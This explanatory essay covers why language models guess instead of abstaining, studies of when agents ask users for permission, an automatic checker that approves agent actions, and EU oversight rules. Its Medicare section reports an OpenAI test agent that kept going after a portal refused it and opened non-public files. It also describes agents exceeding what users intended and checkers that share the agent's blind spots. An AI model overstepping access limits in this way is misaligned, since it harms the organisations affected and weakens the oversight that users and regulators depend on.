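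In the German design, a radiologist's signature could hide this question. Leibig and colleagues would have the AI present the scans it clears as prefilled normal reports and leave the final decision to the radiologist. For 10,000 women, that means about 6,300 reports. The Nottingham readers took 25 seconds over a scan without marks. At that rate, checking the reports properly would take 44 hours, and the AI would save hardly any work. At three seconds each, it would take about five hours, but the radiologist would be liable for thousands of scans they had barely seen.

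## Language models and software agents: stopping to ask and going wrong

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write a fluent answer whether or not it has any basis for one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

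Confident falsehoods of this kind are called hallucinations. They are errors on questions where the model should have abstained, and they usually come without any warning, because a wrong date, for example, reads just like a right one.

### Why a model guesses

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It can learn the patterns of spelling and grammar, but birthdays follow no such pattern. If a person's birthday appears only once in the text, the model has little to distinguish it from the other 364 dates. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that after this stage a model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. A model rarely gets a country's capital wrong, because the text repeats capitals many times.

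OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can say "I don't know" instead. Developers train models further after the first stage, partly to reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues blame the hallucinations that remain on the tests developers use to judge the result. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score it below an answer with made-up facts.

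Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40 and gets four right, so it scores 64 and ranks higher despite giving 36 wrong answers.

Developers don't have to optimize for what the tests reward. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, and OpenAI released it even though its accuracy is slightly lower.

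Tests are probably not the only cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so the model learns to sound sure.

### Scoring a wrong answer below a blank

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers, as some school exams do, and stating the penalty in the question. For example, a question might include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 75% confident. A right answer then scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores minus 3.

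If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − 3 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3,

which is above zero only when *p* is above 75%.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score for answering | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0 |

For any confidence threshold *t*, the penalty is *t* / (1 − *t*), so a 90% threshold needs a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula yields 3, the figure in the 2026 version.) This is Chow's rule in another form, since at the 75% threshold abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 4 points less. With a penalty of 3, the model that abstained in the earlier example still scores 60, while the one that guessed drops to 64 − 108, or −44.

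Tests have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that the established tests do this too, and that they state the penalty in the question. Separate tests for hallucination already exist, but they rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers compete on. When the penalty is stated, one model can perform best whatever the penalty is, by adjusting how often it abstains. Otherwise, the ranking depends on a trade-off between accuracy and caution that each developer has to guess.

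The 2026 paper shows why accuracy scores discourage caution. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This check reduced errors for all four models, but it also lowered their accuracy by discarding some correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

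One weakness of the proposal is that ordinary users don't state a penalty. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose won't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. The new tests would measure whether a model can adjust its caution to a stated penalty, but the developer would still have to choose how cautious it should be when users don't state one.

### AbstentionBench

Some questions can't be answered however much a model knows. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, which the model should ask for.

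Their test combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. These cover six situations: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the model's information is out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the background lacks a necessary fact, or the user's intention is unclear. For some mathematics and science questions, the researchers deleted the background and left only the final question. Another language model judged whether each reply counted as an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample.

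The 20 models tested did very well at abstaining on some question sets, such as famous unsolved questions, but almost never abstained on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models gave more correct answers but, surprisingly, abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics. When a question left out a necessary fact, they often invented it. Letting them work for longer generally raised accuracy and either left abstention unchanged or reduced it. Two pairs of models are a small sample, and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort.

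The models often expressed doubt in their working that they left out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. This is encouraging, because it is easier to train a model to report doubt it already has than to train it to doubt in the first place. In AbstentionBench, instructions describing when to abstain also helped and caused few needless abstentions.

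All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how often current ones abstain. More recent evidence suggests that higher accuracy hasn't solved the problem. According to the website Live in the Future, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57% of questions correctly, a record for that test. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times in ten instead of abstaining. Out of 100 questions, that is about 38 wrong answers and five abstentions. With a penalty of 3 points for each error, the record score would become about −57, although a model told of the penalty might have abstained more.

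### Questions, interruptions and permission requests

A software agent is a language model that can also act, for example by running commands, changing files or sending messages. Its errors may take effect before anyone reads them, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until someone relies on it.

A user can step in at three points. The agent may stop and ask a question, which is a referral. The user may interrupt the agent while it works, which can lead to an override. Or the program's settings may require it to request permission before an action, whether or not the agent is unsure. Only an interruption depends on the user noticing a problem unprompted, and counting all three as "human oversight" hides this difference.

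The best field data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions and found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The study also categorized why the agent stopped and why users interrupted it.

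| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
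| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many interruptions therefore have nothing to do with errors, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of how often the agent goes wrong. As Anthropic acknowledges, the number of questions doesn't show that the agent asks at the right moments. Another Claude model classified the reasons. Programming is also unusually easy to supervise because the user can run the code and see whether it works.

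Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. By their 750th session, they also let it run without asking permission in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, and someone who has turned off permission requests can't stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it.

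### How readily users approve

Users approved 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of the commands were harmless.

An experiment in the later post is better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers' own files weren't at risk, so they may have been less careful than someone working on a real project, but that doesn't easily explain why the refusal rate fell as they saw more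 requests.

Users pay more attention to plans than to commands. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but users are clearly reading the plans. Plans come up less often than commands, and they describe the work in terms of what the user wants.

### Should agents ask less often?

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on most Claude Code plans so that the agent no longer asks permission for each action. An automatic checker now reviews the actions that simpler rules don't already allow. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking permission. In October the company said it would extend this default to most of its other apps.

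The argument for the change is that frequent requests wear down the attention that makes them worthwhile. Chow's rule in its simple form assigns every referral the same penalty, but here each request also makes the user less likely to catch a later danger. In the experiment, the checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and did equally well late in a session. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6% while keeping all those requests.

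Agents can also make fewer requests without being blocked constantly. The coding-tool company Cursor says its checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in the mode that uses it.

The first argument against relying on the checker is that it has to infer whether the user agreed to an action, while the user can answer in a second. The testers' commands were plainly dangerous, but many real disputes are about whether the user wanted the action. Anthropic's earlier post reported a test of the checker on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user intended. The checker missed 17%, or about nine, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed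 to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

The agent and the checker are also both Claude models, so they may misinterpret a request in the same way, much as the NATS backup stopped on the same flight plan as the main system. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the checker so that they can't influence the checker's decision to approve something, but this doesn't protect against a mistake that both models make.

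The checker did better in Anthropic's data from real use, but these data are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. Users chose the mode themselves, though, and may have picked manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also ran or commissioned all these tests of its product.

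Each side has a good argument for some actions. An agent needn't ask before running a routine command that the user can undo, but it should ask before deleting a company's database. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. In a February study, it estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. If an agent requested permission only for those, a job with 250 actions would produce about two requests, few enough for the user to read properly. This is difficult because the agent has to recognise an irreversible action before taking it.

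### The Medicare portal, June 2026

Questions and permission requests help only when someone is there to receive them. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased agent on a research task about medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal had first refused it certain information. An agent that treated a refusal as a reason to stop and ask would not have gone on to open the files.

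The files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. The incident was serious because it took so long to surface. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

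| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent opened the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident during a review of past tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a weakness |
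| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the incident |

The error went unreported to the government for 83 days. For up to eight weeks, OpenAI didn't know about it. The company found it only because a separate incident, in which its agents attacked the technology company Hugging Face, prompted it to search its old records. OpenAI then knew about the error for four weeks before the government did. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company said it had spent those weeks validating and investigating the facts.

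The warning then moved slowly inside the government. OpenAI had emailed an address for security tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Services Australia could receive a warning but had no rule that brought this one quickly to the people who had to respond.

Searching for incidents afterwards is also expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to examine about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. An alarm at the time would have cost far less, provided that someone had worked out beforehand what should trigger it.

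### Who answered for it

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared for the company at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon apologised and said the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

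Kwon said OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers because staff had seen the matter as technical and contacted their technical counterparts. The mistake is understandable, and a fallback rule naming the recipient and setting a deadline would have prevented it. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet. The company had since told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

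The hearing produced an apology and promises but no penalty. The government separately set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the breach was a crime. The government was also considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which Kwon said OpenAI would support. This would help because an affected organisation can't challenge an error it hasn't heard about, and the company that knows about the error has an obvious reason to delay disclosing it.

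### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The human oversight rule in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit. It normally doesn't cover a general programming agent.

The article requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

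- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot signs that it isn't working properly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it safely.

This is close to Anthropic's recommendation in its February study that laws focus on whether people can monitor and intervene. The study warns against making people approve every action. Article 14 requires human confirmation before action only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face. At least two competent people must then verify the match separately. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

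None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems whose use makes them high-risk, such as those for recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts.

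The duty on automation bias looks the hardest to meet. Radiologists who know that an AI system can be wrong still follow its wrong suggestions, and the permission experiment suggests that people's attention fades within a single session. A maker could satisfy the duty's wording with a warning on the screen. To test whether the oversight works, a regulator could insert known errors among the cases overseers review, as Anthropic's researchers did with dangerous commands, and count how many the overseers catch.
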